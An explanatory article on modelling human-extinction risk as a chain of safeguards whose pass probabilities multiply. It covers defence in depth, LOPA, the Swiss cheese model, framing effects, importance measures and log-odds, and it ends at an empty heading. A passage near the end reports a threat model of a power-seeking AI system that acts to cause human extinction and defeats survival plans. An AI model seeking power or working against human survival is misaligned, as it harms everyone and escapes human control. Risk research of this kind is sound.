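# Comparing safeguards at different stages of a catastrophe when the total risk is a product

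## How a catastrophe can be modelled as a chain of failed safeguards

Large disasters seldom happen in a single step. For example, a reactor overheats, its shutdown system fails, and the building around it leaks. Safety engineers, and more recently researchers who study human extinction, model such disasters by dividing the path to them into stages, placing a safeguard at each stage, and assuming that the disaster happens only if every safeguard fails. The probability of the disaster is then the product of the probabilities of failure at each stage.

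The model is useful because it puts very different kinds of work on one scale. A treaty on laboratory safety and a bunker full of food each lower one factor in a product. One can then ask which factor is best to lower, and so whether money should go to preventing disasters, containing them, or surviving them.

A *layer* is a stage at which people can still stop a developing catastrophe. Its *pass probability* is the probability that a threat gets through it, given that the threat got through all earlier layers. The *total risk* is the probability of the final outcome.

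### Prevention, response and resilience

In 2020, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, introduced a three-layer version of this model for human extinction. New kinds of harm appear all the time, but nearly all of them pose essentially no risk of killing everyone. The paper attributes this to three broad layers of protection.

Prevention lowers the probability that a catastrophe starts. Ordinary human behaviour provides some of this protection, because people expand activities that help them and discourage activities that hurt them. To cause a catastrophe, a harmful process must therefore need very little human help or get around that tendency. Response lowers the probability that a catastrophe, once started, grows into a global one that might threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience lowers the probability that a global catastrophe ends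 in extinction. People live scattered across the planet, some out of contact for months or with several years of stored food, and a small number of survivors might be able to rebuild.

These words have slightly different meanings here than in everyday use. The United Nations' disaster agency uses "response" to mean emergency services during and just after a disaster. Here it also includes work done years ahead, provided that work limits damage once it has started. For example, a vaccine factory that a government builds a decade before any outbreak would count as response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and one activity may help at more than one stage.

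One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus, which grows into a pandemic and eventually kills everyone. At the prevention layer this is a "malicious" risk, because a small group knows about the harm and intends it. Efforts against extremism or limits on access to dangerous information might stop it. If a similar pathogen escaped from an experiment despite safety precautions, it would be an "accident" risk, and better operating routines and failsafe designs would help.

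Once the virus is spreading it is a "cascading" risk: the damage grows through many moderate steps. That gives people repeated chances to intervene, and since epidemics grow exponentially, an early intervention may achieve far more than a late one. A long incubation period works against them, because the infection can travel a long way before anyone recognises the hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, a short delay between detection and action, and contingency plans that the disaster itself cannot knock out. (Their example of the last is not to keep the plan for a power cut on a computer.)

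For the final stage, they class the virus as a "vector" risk, one that people carry with them wherever they go. It would still have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says that a disease would have to spread to nearly all humans and either be extremely lethal or cause infertility at extremely high rates. The historical cases in that review fall well short. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed, on one estimate, 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The last pass probability is therefore presumably small for natural diseases, but history is a much weaker guide for a pathogen that someone has designed.

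### Why the probabilities multiply

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the cases with A in which B happens as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Now fix a threat and a period, say from today until 2100. Let C mean that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, G that it goes on to cause a global catastrophe, and E that it goes on to cause extinction. Applying the rule twice gives

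P(C and G and E) = P(C) × P(G | C) × P(E | C and G)

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. In this model a threat cannot cause extinction without first causing a global catastrophe, or a global catastrophe without first causing a catastrophe, so the left-hand side is simply the probability of extinction from this threat. With p for that total risk and c, g and e for the three pass probabilities, the result is the formula that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use:

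p = c × g × e

The formula holds whether or not the layers fail independently. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, as with separate tosses of a coin. Multiplying the *unconditional* probabilities P(A) and P(B) gives the probability that both occur only if the events are independent. The chain rule instead multiplies P(A) by P(B | A), which already accounts for any dependence between them.

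Multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards can give a misleading estimate of risk if those probabilities ignore the conditions of the accident. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) use the accident in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* to argue for layered defences in AI development. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last one held. If an engineer had estimated how often each mechanism fails on a bomb in storage and multiplied the four numbers, the result would have been tiny, but it would have greatly underestimated the risk in this accident. With the aircraft breaking up in the air, three of the four mechanisms were far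 more likely to fail, and nearly all the protection came from a single switch.

A similar but less obvious mistake is possible with e, the probability of extinction among threats that have already got past prevention and response. Those threats are not typical. A disease that gets that far is likely to be unusually hard to detect or unusually fast, and it may also be unusually hard to survive.

### A running example

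If c = 0.20, g = 0.50 and e = 0.01, the threat has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe during the period. A catastrophe has an even chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The total risk is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real danger.

It helps to picture 1,000 runs of the same century:

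| What happens | Probability | Runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention holds | 0.80 | 800 |
| Prevention fails, response holds | 0.20 × 0.50 | 100 |
| Prevention and response fail, resilience holds | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.99 | 99 |
| All three layers fail | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.01 | 1 |

People who estimate such risks seldom give conditional probabilities directly, but dividing one of their estimates by another often yields them. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports some results from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, in which participants estimated several dangers up to 2100. For engineered pandemics, the estimates were 10% for more than a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. Anything that causes extinction also causes more than a billion deaths, so the implied probability of extinction given a pandemic of that size is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. For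 natural pandemics, the estimates were 5% and 0.05%, which imply a conditional probability of 0.01.

These numbers are unreliable because the survey was informal, it is eighteen years old, and a ratio of two group estimates may not match what any one participant believed. Even so, they imply that the same layer, resilience, has a pass probability twenty times higher against one kind of pandemic than against the other. A pass probability describes a layer facing a particular threat, so it makes little sense to assess humanity's resilience without specifying the threat.

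An improvement to a layer can be measured in two ways. A *proportional reduction* is a cut stated as a share of the starting probability, and an *absolute reduction* is a cut stated in percentage points. If better outbreak detection lowers g from 0.50 to 0.25, the proportional reduction is a half and the absolute reduction is 25 percentage points. If better shelters lower e from 0.01 to 0.005, the proportional reduction is also a half, but the absolute reduction is only half a percentage point. Comparing the two in percentage points makes detection look fifty times as effective, although either change halves the total risk.

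### Chains and lists

A chain differs from a list of separate dangers, any one of which is enough to cause the catastrophe. For example, faulty wiring, a pan left on the stove, or lightning can each burn down a house without the others.

Suppose the three numbers from the running example were the probabilities of three separate and independent dangers. The household escapes only if it avoids all of them, so the probability of disaster is

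1 − (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.99) = 0.604

The chain gave 0.001. The numbers are the same, and one structure yields a risk about six hundred times as large as the other. (Independence does matter in this calculation, because 0.80, 0.50 and 0.99 are unconditional probabilities.)

Improvements also affect the total differently. In the list, halving the danger of 0.01 lowers the total only from 0.604 to about 0.602, while halving the danger of 0.50 lowers it to about 0.406. The same proportional reduction therefore helps most when applied to the largest entry. People who apply the chain's arithmetic to a list will overrate work on the small entries. Applying the list's arithmetic to a chain leads people to neglect a layer merely because its pass probability is already low.

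Most real problems combine a list with chains. Several *routes* lead to the final outcome, and these form the list. Each route has its own chain of pass probabilities.

### Where the model comes from

Engineers used layered safeguards long before anyone applied the idea to extinction. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates the arrival of the idea in nuclear power, where it is called "defence in depth", to the 1960s and early 1970s. The fullest statement of it is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes an early scheme with three levels: cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and engineered systems for accidents. Later versions, which drew on the lessons of Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, have five levels, the last of which is the emergency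 response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, so the levels follow the same order as the conditions in the chain rule.

The 1996 report also gives probabilities for a two-step chain. It assumes that future plants will have a probability of severe core damage below 1 in 100,000 per year of operation, and that a major release of radioactive material will be at least ten times less likely than core damage. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) gives the product, around 1 in a million per year, and repeats the 1996 report's warning that values much smaller than these would be difficult to validate.

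The nuclear engineers ranked prevention first. They reasoned that a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves its normal state, so measures to keep it in that state generally work better than measures to limit the damage afterwards. This reasoning is specific to reactors and does not follow from multiplying the probabilities. By 2024 the advisory group was asking for improvements in mitigation as well as prevention.

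The chemical industry puts a number on each safeguard, using a method called *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). The method grew out of disputes over how many safeguards a plant needs. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety book that codified it, says companies sometimes settled these disputes by emotional appeal or by the loudness or persistence of one person. In LOPA, the analyst takes the number of times a year that something goes wrong and multiplies it by each layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the probability that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. Course slides from Purdue University state that this method assumes there is no accident if any one layer works as intended.

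Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, gives a worked case from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It follows the pattern of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour found a source of ignition. An imaginary site fills its tanks from ships 50 times a year. About once in 200 fillings, staff open the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full, so this happens 0.25 times a year. Three layers could stop the overflow: an alarm with an operator to answer it, a separate check by a second operator, and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten. The vapour ignites with probability 0.8, and the weather is calm enough for this kind of explosion with probability 0.03. The expected frequency is

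0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.000006

or six explosions per million years, against a target of one per ten million. The weather, which nobody at the site controls, does more in this calculation than any single safeguard.

Wrong valves are one of five initiating events that Chambers lists. Another is a level gauge that sticks or reads low. The alarm takes its reading from that gauge, so Chambers sets the alarm's probability of failure to 1 in this chain, although it is 0.1 in another. Each event has its own chain, and any of them can cause the explosion, so Chambers adds the results to get a total of about 22 explosions per million years. An analyst who looked only at the worst chain would conclude that the site needs one more safeguard that fails at most once in 60 demands, when the total requires one that fails at most about once in 220.

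LOPA produces a frequency per year, whereas p in the extinction model is a probability over a fixed period. LOPA also counts only layers that are independent of each other and of the initiating event, so an analyst can use a general failure rate for an alarm, for example, as if it were the conditional one. Researchers who study extinction have no such failure rates to use.

The most familiar picture of a catastrophe as a chain of failed safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), it began in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who knew defence in depth from his own industry, drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the version that made the model famous to an audience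 of doctors. It compares each defence to a slice of cheese with many holes, except that these holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally hurt anyone. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Critics have called Reason's Swiss cheese model simplistic and too general, but Larouzee and Le Coze defend it. It is easy to read a method of calculation into the model, though it was never one. If holes took up a tenth of each slice and moved independently, a hazard would get through three slices one time in a thousand. Reason's account gives grounds for doubting that the holes are independent. Poor design or understaffing can leave holes open for years, and at Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another.

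## What equal proportional reductions imply

Halving any one pass probability in a chain halves the total risk, and cutting it by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth. This holds regardless of the probability's size or the layer's place in the chain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking, when trying to reduce the risk of extinction, which of c, g and e one can halve the most times.

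### Why size and position drop out

Write r for the proportional reduction, so that r is 0.5 for a halving and 0.1 for a cut of a tenth. The improved layer's pass probability is then (1 − r) times what it was before. If the improved layer is prevention, the new total risk is

new p = [(1 − r) × c] × g × e = (1 − r) × (c × g × e) = (1 − r) × p

Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, cutting g or e by the fraction r also multiplies the total risk by (1 − r), as does cutting any single factor in a longer chain. The result is exact for any r and does not depend on how large c was.

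The proof uses the *fixed-factor assumption*, that improving one layer leaves the other pass probabilities unchanged, so g and e have the same values in the new total as in the old one. This assumption is a claim about real safeguards, so algebra cannot establish it.

It may seem odd that a late layer counts as much as an early one, when so few threats ever reach it. The running example had c = 0.20, g = 0.50 and e = 0.01. Here is what a halving at each layer does to 1,000 runs of the same century, on average:

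| Change | Catastrophes | Global catastrophes | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Halve c | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Halve g | 200 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Halve e | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

Halving c prevents 100 catastrophes, but only one in 200 of them would have ended in extinction, so it prevents half an extinction. Halving e prevents no catastrophes at all. It also prevents half an extinction, because every failure at that layer is an extinction. A late layer faces fewer threats, but each of them is closer to the final outcome, and the two effects cancel exactly. (The middle columns do differ, which matters to anyone who also cares about catastrophes that humanity survives.)

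Logarithms give another way to see this, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log p = log c + log g + log e

In base 2, each halving lowers a logarithm by exactly 1. For the running example the sum is

−9.97 = −2.32 − 1.00 − 6.64

Without its minus sign, each of these numbers is how many times certainty must be halved to reach the corresponding probability. Response contributes one halving, prevention a little over two, and resilience nearly seven. The total is about ten, which takes the probability from certainty to one in a thousand. Resilience therefore provides two thirds of the protection in this example, but that is no argument for or against working on it, because halving the probability at any stage adds one to the total.

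### Several improvements at once

Each successive halving lowers the logarithm of the total risk by the same amount, but it removes half as much risk as the one before because less risk is left to remove. Suppose one project halves c and another then halves e. The total risk falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and then to 0.00025, a quarter of its original level. A third halving, at the response stage, would leave an eighth.

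This makes it awkward to divide credit. Suppose three teams each halve the pass probability of a different layer. Each can truthfully tell its funders that its work alone would have removed 50% of the original risk. The three claims add up to 150%, although the teams together removed only 87.5%.

With all three improvements in place, undoing any one of them would add back 12.5% of the original risk. Crediting each team with that amount accounts for only 37.5% of the original risk, although the three improvements together removed 87.5%. One could instead credit the teams in the order in which they finished, with 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Those shares add up to 87.5%, but each team's share then depends on when it finished.

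Extinction occurs only if all three layers fail, so in the extreme case where one layer never fails, the whole risk disappears. This is true of any of the three, so each could prevent 100% of the risk, and the shares sum to 300%. The arithmetic is correct, because the sum counts the same extinction as preventable once for each layer.

Measuring each team's contribution by the fall in log p avoids the double counting. If three teams each halve p, each accounts for a third of the total fall in log p, whatever order they worked in. A funder who wants shares that add up could use this convention, though it does not settle what each team deserves.

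### Equal cuts in percentage points

The picture changes completely if the cuts are equal in absolute terms. Lowering one pass probability by a fixed amount lowers the total by that amount times the other pass probabilities. For example, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e. In the running example, a cut of 0.005, or half a percentage point, has these effects:

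| Layer | Pass probability before and after | Share of it removed | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (c) | 0.20 to 0.195 | 2.5% | 0.000025 |
| Response (g) | 0.50 to 0.495 | 1% | 0.00001 |
| Resilience (e) | 0.01 to 0.005 | 50% | 0.0005 |

The same cut of half a percentage point lowers the total risk 20 times as much at resilience as at prevention, and 50 times as much as at response. Cutting the smallest factor helps most because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small number. Equivalently, a cut in e is multiplied by c and g, which are large, while a cut in g is multiplied by the tiny e. The two explanations are equivalent because the product of the other factors is p divided by the factor being cut.

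This does not show that improving resilience takes less effort for the same reduction in risk. A cut of 0.005 removes half of e but only a hundredth of g, so there is no reason to expect the two cuts to take similar effort. The comparison also fails for larger cuts, because e is only 0.01 and cannot fall by 0.1, as c or g conceivably could.

So percentage points can mislead in two opposite directions. Counting the points each project achieved made outbreak detection look better than shelters, although both projects halved the total risk. But someone who assumes that every layer's pass probability can be cut by the same number of points will overrate work on layers where that probability is small.

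### How people judge protection at one stage

One can describe an improvement to a layer by its effect once a threat has reached that layer or by its effect on the total risk. In the running example, "shelters cut the chance of extinction after a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%" and "shelters cut the chance of extinction this century from 0.1% to 0.05%" describe the same change. People's choice between projects should not depend on which description they hear, but experiments suggest that it often does.

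The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave three groups of people a choice between gambles, and one participant in ten played for real money:

- 77 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Of these, 78% took the sure $30.
- 85 people faced a game with two stages. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at once with nothing, and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offered the same choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30.
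- 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Only 42% chose the $30.

The two-stage game and the last problem are identical in their outcomes and probabilities, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Yet people treated the two-stage game like the problem with a sure $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*. The $30 seems certain but is certain only for players who reach the second stage.

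They also gave all three problems to another 205 people, with no real money at stake. More than three quarters made matching choices in the sure $30 problem and the two-stage game, but fewer than half did so in the two-stage game and its one-stage equivalent.

A version about an epidemic is closer to the subject of catastrophes. Respondents learned that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. In that case, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and under the other there was an 80% chance that 100 would die. The overall choice was therefore between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. Most people preferred the first option when they saw these overall odds, but the second when they saw the two stages. The two-stage preferences matched those of people who were simply choosing between a sure loss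 of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, tested the idea on vaccination. Half of the college students read about a disease that would affect 20% of the population and a vaccine that protects half of the people who take it. The other half read that the disease had two strains, each affecting a different 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Either vaccine lowers a person's risk from 20% to 10%. Of the students who read the two-strain version, 57% said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read the other version.

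The two strains are separate routes to illness, not layers in a chain, so the students were comparing closing one route with partly defending against both. The result still matters for anyone who has to win support for protective work, because a project that completely eliminates one identifiable danger may attract more support than one that reduces risk by the same amount without eliminating any single danger.

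Later vaccine studies found the same preference. *100% of anything looks good* (Li) reports that 470 participants preferred a vaccine that was 100% effective against infections causing 70% of cancer cases to one that was 70% effective against infections causing all of them. A second study, with 129 participants, suggested that people like any 100%, even when it describes the range of targets and not the effectiveness. *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect* (Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, 2019) reports pseudocertainty but no separate effect of that kind.

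They also tried two remedies. Among 435 online participants, stating the vaccine's overall effectiveness reduced the bias, but only for people better with numbers. Among 285 students, a pictograph reduced it for everyone.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to prospect theory, their account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. In this theory, people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and Alí, 2020) repeated the original study, which had organised 20 choices into 13 contrasts. With over 4,000 people in 19 countries, it replicated 12 of the 13 contrasts, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

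These experiments are indirect evidence about how people would judge a chain of safeguards. They mostly concern the appeal of certainty, and none asked people to choose between halving the risk at an early layer and halving it at a late one. Professional training may not protect much against such errors either. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people chose between two lung cancer treatments after seeing the outcomes as either survival rates or death rates. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

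They also discuss how converting all options into one standard form before comparing them would make choices consistent. For a chain of safeguards, the obvious standard form is the total risk with and without each project.

### How reliability engineers rank components

Engineers often need to know which part of a system matters most, for example to decide which pumps to inspect more often. They use numerical scores called *importance measures*, and several of these give conflicting results for the running example, even though it has only three numbers.

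Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give a convenient notation. Let X be the failure probability of one component. The total risk is then aX + b, where aX covers every combination of failures that includes this component, and b covers all the others. In a single chain every layer has to fail, so b is zero and a is the product of the other pass probabilities. The main measures then become very simple:

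- *Birnbaum importance* is the rate at which the total risk changes as X changes, which is a. For prevention it is 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the total risk that involves the component, or aX / (aX + b). In a single chain it is always 1.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the number of times larger the total risk would be if the component were certain to fail, or (a + b) / (aX + b). In a single chain this is 1/X.
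- *Criticality importance* is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by X and divided by the total risk. It gives the percentage change in the total for a 1% change in X, which economists call an elasticity. In a single chain it is always 1.

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, added the *differential importance measure*. Suppose every component's probability changes a little. The measure is the share of the resulting change in total risk that comes from one component. To calculate it, one has to decide how the small changes compare with each other. If they are equal in absolute terms, prevention's share is

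0.005 / (0.005 + 0.002 + 0.1) = 0.047

If they are equal in proportional terms, every layer contributes the same amount and each gets a third.

| Measure | Prevention (0.20) | Response (0.50) | Resilience (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Criticality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differential, equal absolute changes | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
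| Differential, equal proportional changes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Resilience is overwhelmingly the most important layer if every probability changes by the same small amount, but exactly as important as the others if every probability changes by the same proportion. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, explains that ranking components by Birnbaum importance assumes the first kind of change, while ranking them by criticality assumes the second.

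Risk achievement worth measures how many times larger the total risk would be if a layer were lost. Its value of 100 for resilience means that losing resilience would raise the total risk from one in a thousand to one in ten. This is a reason to maintain existing resilience, but it does not mean that further improvements would be especially valuable. Borgonovo warns that when failures depend on each other, one cannot set one probability to 1 without adjusting the others. Without prevention, for instance, response would face many ordinary threats that it could easily stop, so the total risk might rise less than fivefold.

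The Fussell-Vesely scores express the credit problem formally. The three scores add up to 3, but the group's score is only 1 because, as Borgonovo notes, a group of events that must all happen together has the same score as each member. The differential measure was designed to be additive, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. But Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, class it among the measures for small changes. If all three pass probabilities fall by 1%, the total falls by 2.97%, which is close to the sum of 3%. If all three fall by half, the total falls by 87.5%, so the sum of 150% is useless as an estimate.

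Scores that are relative to the total can also change in confusing ways when a system can fail in several ways. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a water line that stops flowing if its only pump, its only valve or its pipe fails. Adding a second pump and valve lowers the probability of failure from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. But it raises the pipe's Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.001 to 0.47, although the pipe is no worse than before.

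For this reason they prefer to plot each component's Birnbaum importance against its failure probability, and to treat components as carrying equal risk when the product of the two is the same. In a single chain, that product equals the total risk for every layer: 0.005 × 0.20, 0.002 × 0.50 and 0.1 × 0.01 are all 0.001. Cutting any layer's failure probability by the same proportion therefore reduces the total risk by the same amount.

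Proportional reductions can be compared even between factors with different units, because a halving has no units. Borgonovo points out that one cannot compare the Birnbaum score of a frequency, such as the 0.25 wrong valves a year at the imaginary fuel depot, with that of a probability, because the two have different units.

That is not enough to justify assuming equal proportional changes when choosing projects. If halving e cost a thousand times as much as halving g, or were impossible with any known technology, every number in the table would stay the same, because none of the measures accounts for cost or feasibility. For the same reason, the three shares of one third do not imply that a budget should be split equally.

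## When a probability is easy or hard to halve

Halving any layer's pass probability halves the total risk, so the choice between layers depends on how much each halving costs. In the running example, if halving c through safer laboratories would cost $80 million and halving e through shelters would cost $20 million, the shelters are the better buy. This *cost per halving* usually rises as diminishing returns set in, and the comparison can also include scarce expertise and time.

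Such figures are hard to find for extinction risks, so it would help if the size of a pass probability indicated how hard it is to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does, because a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Owen Cotton-Barratt explained the reasoning in a podcast interview with Arden Koehler, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

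### Layers that almost always fail

If a threat has a 10% chance of getting through a layer, a lot of work might bring that down to 5%, which halves the total risk. If the chance is 99.99%, a lot of work might bring it down to 99.98%. That doubles the chance that the layer holds, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but lowers the total risk by only about one part in 10,000.

Doubling the chance of safety would be very valuable if the two probabilities belonged to separate dangers, because people would then have to survive both. If the dangers are independent and have probabilities of 99.99% and 10%, the chance of surviving both is 0.0001 × 0.90 = 0.00009. Lowering 99.99% to 99.98% doubles that chance, while lowering 10% to 5% raises it by only about 6%. In the first experiment in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), 783 participants divided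 an imaginary $100 million between three such dangers. On the whole, they gave too little to the dangers they were least likely to survive. In a chain, people are safe if any one layer holds, so they can leave a nearly hopeless layer alone and rely on the others.

Cotton-Barratt illustrates the difficulty with ten-sided dice. Suppose people get through some stage of a disaster only if five dice all show a 1, where each die stands for a separate thing that has to go right. The probability of safety is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.00001, so the layer fails 99.999% of the time. Suppose a safety project then makes one of those things more likely to go right, so that its die can show any number from 1 to 5. Safety becomes five times as likely, but the layer still fails 99.995% of the time because the other four dice still have to show a 1.

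To halve the probability of failure, people would have to remove four of the dice and make the fifth easier. Removing the four one at a time lowers the probability to 99.99%, 99.9%, 99% and then 90%, and making the last die easier lowers it to 50%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the last two steps, so a programme that runs out of money halfway would barely lower the probability.

In the opposite case, disaster happens only if all five dice come up badly. Four of them must show a 10 and the fifth must show a 9 or a 10, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002%. If a project makes the modest change of ensuring that only a 10 counts as bad on the fifth die, the probability halves to 0.001%.

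The difference comes from how many dice must go wrong for each layer to fail. One bad die is enough to make the near-certain layer fail, so that layer is a small list, whereas the very safe layer is a small chain because it fails only if every die goes wrong.

### Measuring steps in log-odds

Cotton-Barratt's intuition is that probabilities should be stretched out near zero and one, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. *Log-odds* do this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 60% means odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 3 to 2. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number. For a probability x, using natural logarithms,

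L = ln(x / (1 − x))

Cotton-Barratt says that on this scale, going from 1% to 2% is a bit like going from 10% to 20%, from 80% to 90%, or from 98% to 99%. Each step roughly doubles the odds. Going from 10% to 5% and going from 99.99% to 99.98% both roughly halve the odds, although only the first halves the probability.

A little calculus gives the general relation. The rate at which L changes with x is

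dL/dx = 1/x + 1/(1 − x) = 1 / (x(1 − x))

Turning this round, a small step dL changes x by x(1 − x) × dL. Dividing by x gives the proportional change:

dx/x = (1 − x) × dL

A small step in log-odds changes a probability x by a proportion of about (1 − x) times the step. When x is tiny, the proportional reduction is almost as large as the step, but when x is 0.99, it is only a hundredth as large.

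Halving the odds is too large a step for this formula. It changes a probability x to exactly x / (2 − x), a proportional reduction of (1 − x) / (2 − x). The last column below shows how many times one must halve the odds to halve the probability.

| Pass probability | After halving the odds | Proportional reduction | Halvings of the odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.111 | 44% | 1.2 |
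| 0.50 | 0.333 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.818 | 9% | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1% | 6.7 |

If every halving of the odds took the same effort, halving a pass probability of 0.99 would take between six and seven times as much effort as halving one of 0.01. Most of the extra effort goes into the first halving, because once the probability is down to 0.495, halving it again takes only 1.6 halvings of the odds.

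Equal effort could produce equal steps in log-odds, as in the case of a flood wall. Suppose a 5-metre wall has an even chance of holding back the worst flood of the century, and each extra metre halves the odds that water gets over the top. Raising the wall from 1 metre to 2 lowers the probability of a flood from 94% to 89%, because most serious floods would go over either wall. Raising it from 9 to 10 metres lowers the probability from about 6% to 3%.

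Real safeguards may not behave like this wall. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, a commentary on the podcast, Howes (2020) observes that statisticians use log-odds mostly because they are mathematically convenient, which is not evidence that they describe the world well. Howes wants a scale on which every step down deserves equal spending, but is unsure whether log-odds provide one.

### Why this does not favour the strongest layer

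In the interview, Koehler raised the possibility that the best layer to work on might be the one with the lowest pass probability. Prevention evidently works well, so on this view the most effective plan may be to strengthen it until even a medium-sized catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Cotton-Barratt replied that probabilities soon stop getting easier to halve as they get lower. To escape from a laboratory, for example, a pathogen might have to get out of a sealed container and then past the negative air pressure that keeps air from flowing out of the room. Halving its probability of getting past one barrier halves the probability of an escape, whether there are three barriers or nine. Nine barriers make a laboratory much safer than three do, but they don't make its risk any easier to halve.

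The log-odds formula gives the same result. Halving the odds cuts a probability of 0.01 by 49.7% and a probability of 0.0001 by 49.997%, which is almost the same reduction. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis*, a paper on medical statistics, gives a rule of thumb that ratios of odds and ratios of probabilities are about the same when the probabilities are below 0.1. In the running example, with pass probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.01, the last column of the table ranges only from 1.0 to 1.6. Differences in the cost of actual projects could easily outweigh that variation.

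### An asteroid and a hostile AI system

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the argument to a large asteroid, which they call a "large" risk, meaning its effects are already global by the time anyone can react to actual damage. If such an asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will very probably cause a global one, so g is close to 1. They recommend spending on prevention (scanning the sky and deflecting asteroids) and resilience (securing food production) rather than on containing the damage in between.

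This conclusion depends on the size of g and on a physical reason to expect response to fail. An impact that throws enough dust into the atmosphere affects the whole planet at once. But their definition of response includes work done in advance, which they say elsewhere in the paper is particularly important for large risks. The case against response is therefore strongest for measures that would begin after the impact.

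In the podcast, Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which the last layer is the hardest to strengthen. If an AI system has gained a large share of the power in the world and its objectives do not include keeping humans around, he thinks it is probably very hard to prevent extinction, because the system may be deliberately trying to cause it. He thinks efforts should go into preventing a disaster in the first place, or keeping it small if one happens.

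The paper calls this an "agency" risk and explains that an opponent makes resilience harder because it can anticipate survival plans and act against them. A shelter that would protect people from a volcanic winter may be useless against something that is looking for shelters. Cotton-Barratt calls his example a cartoon and thinks perhaps only a small fraction of the ways AI could go badly wrong would resemble it. For the others, e might be well below 1.

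### Koehler's objection

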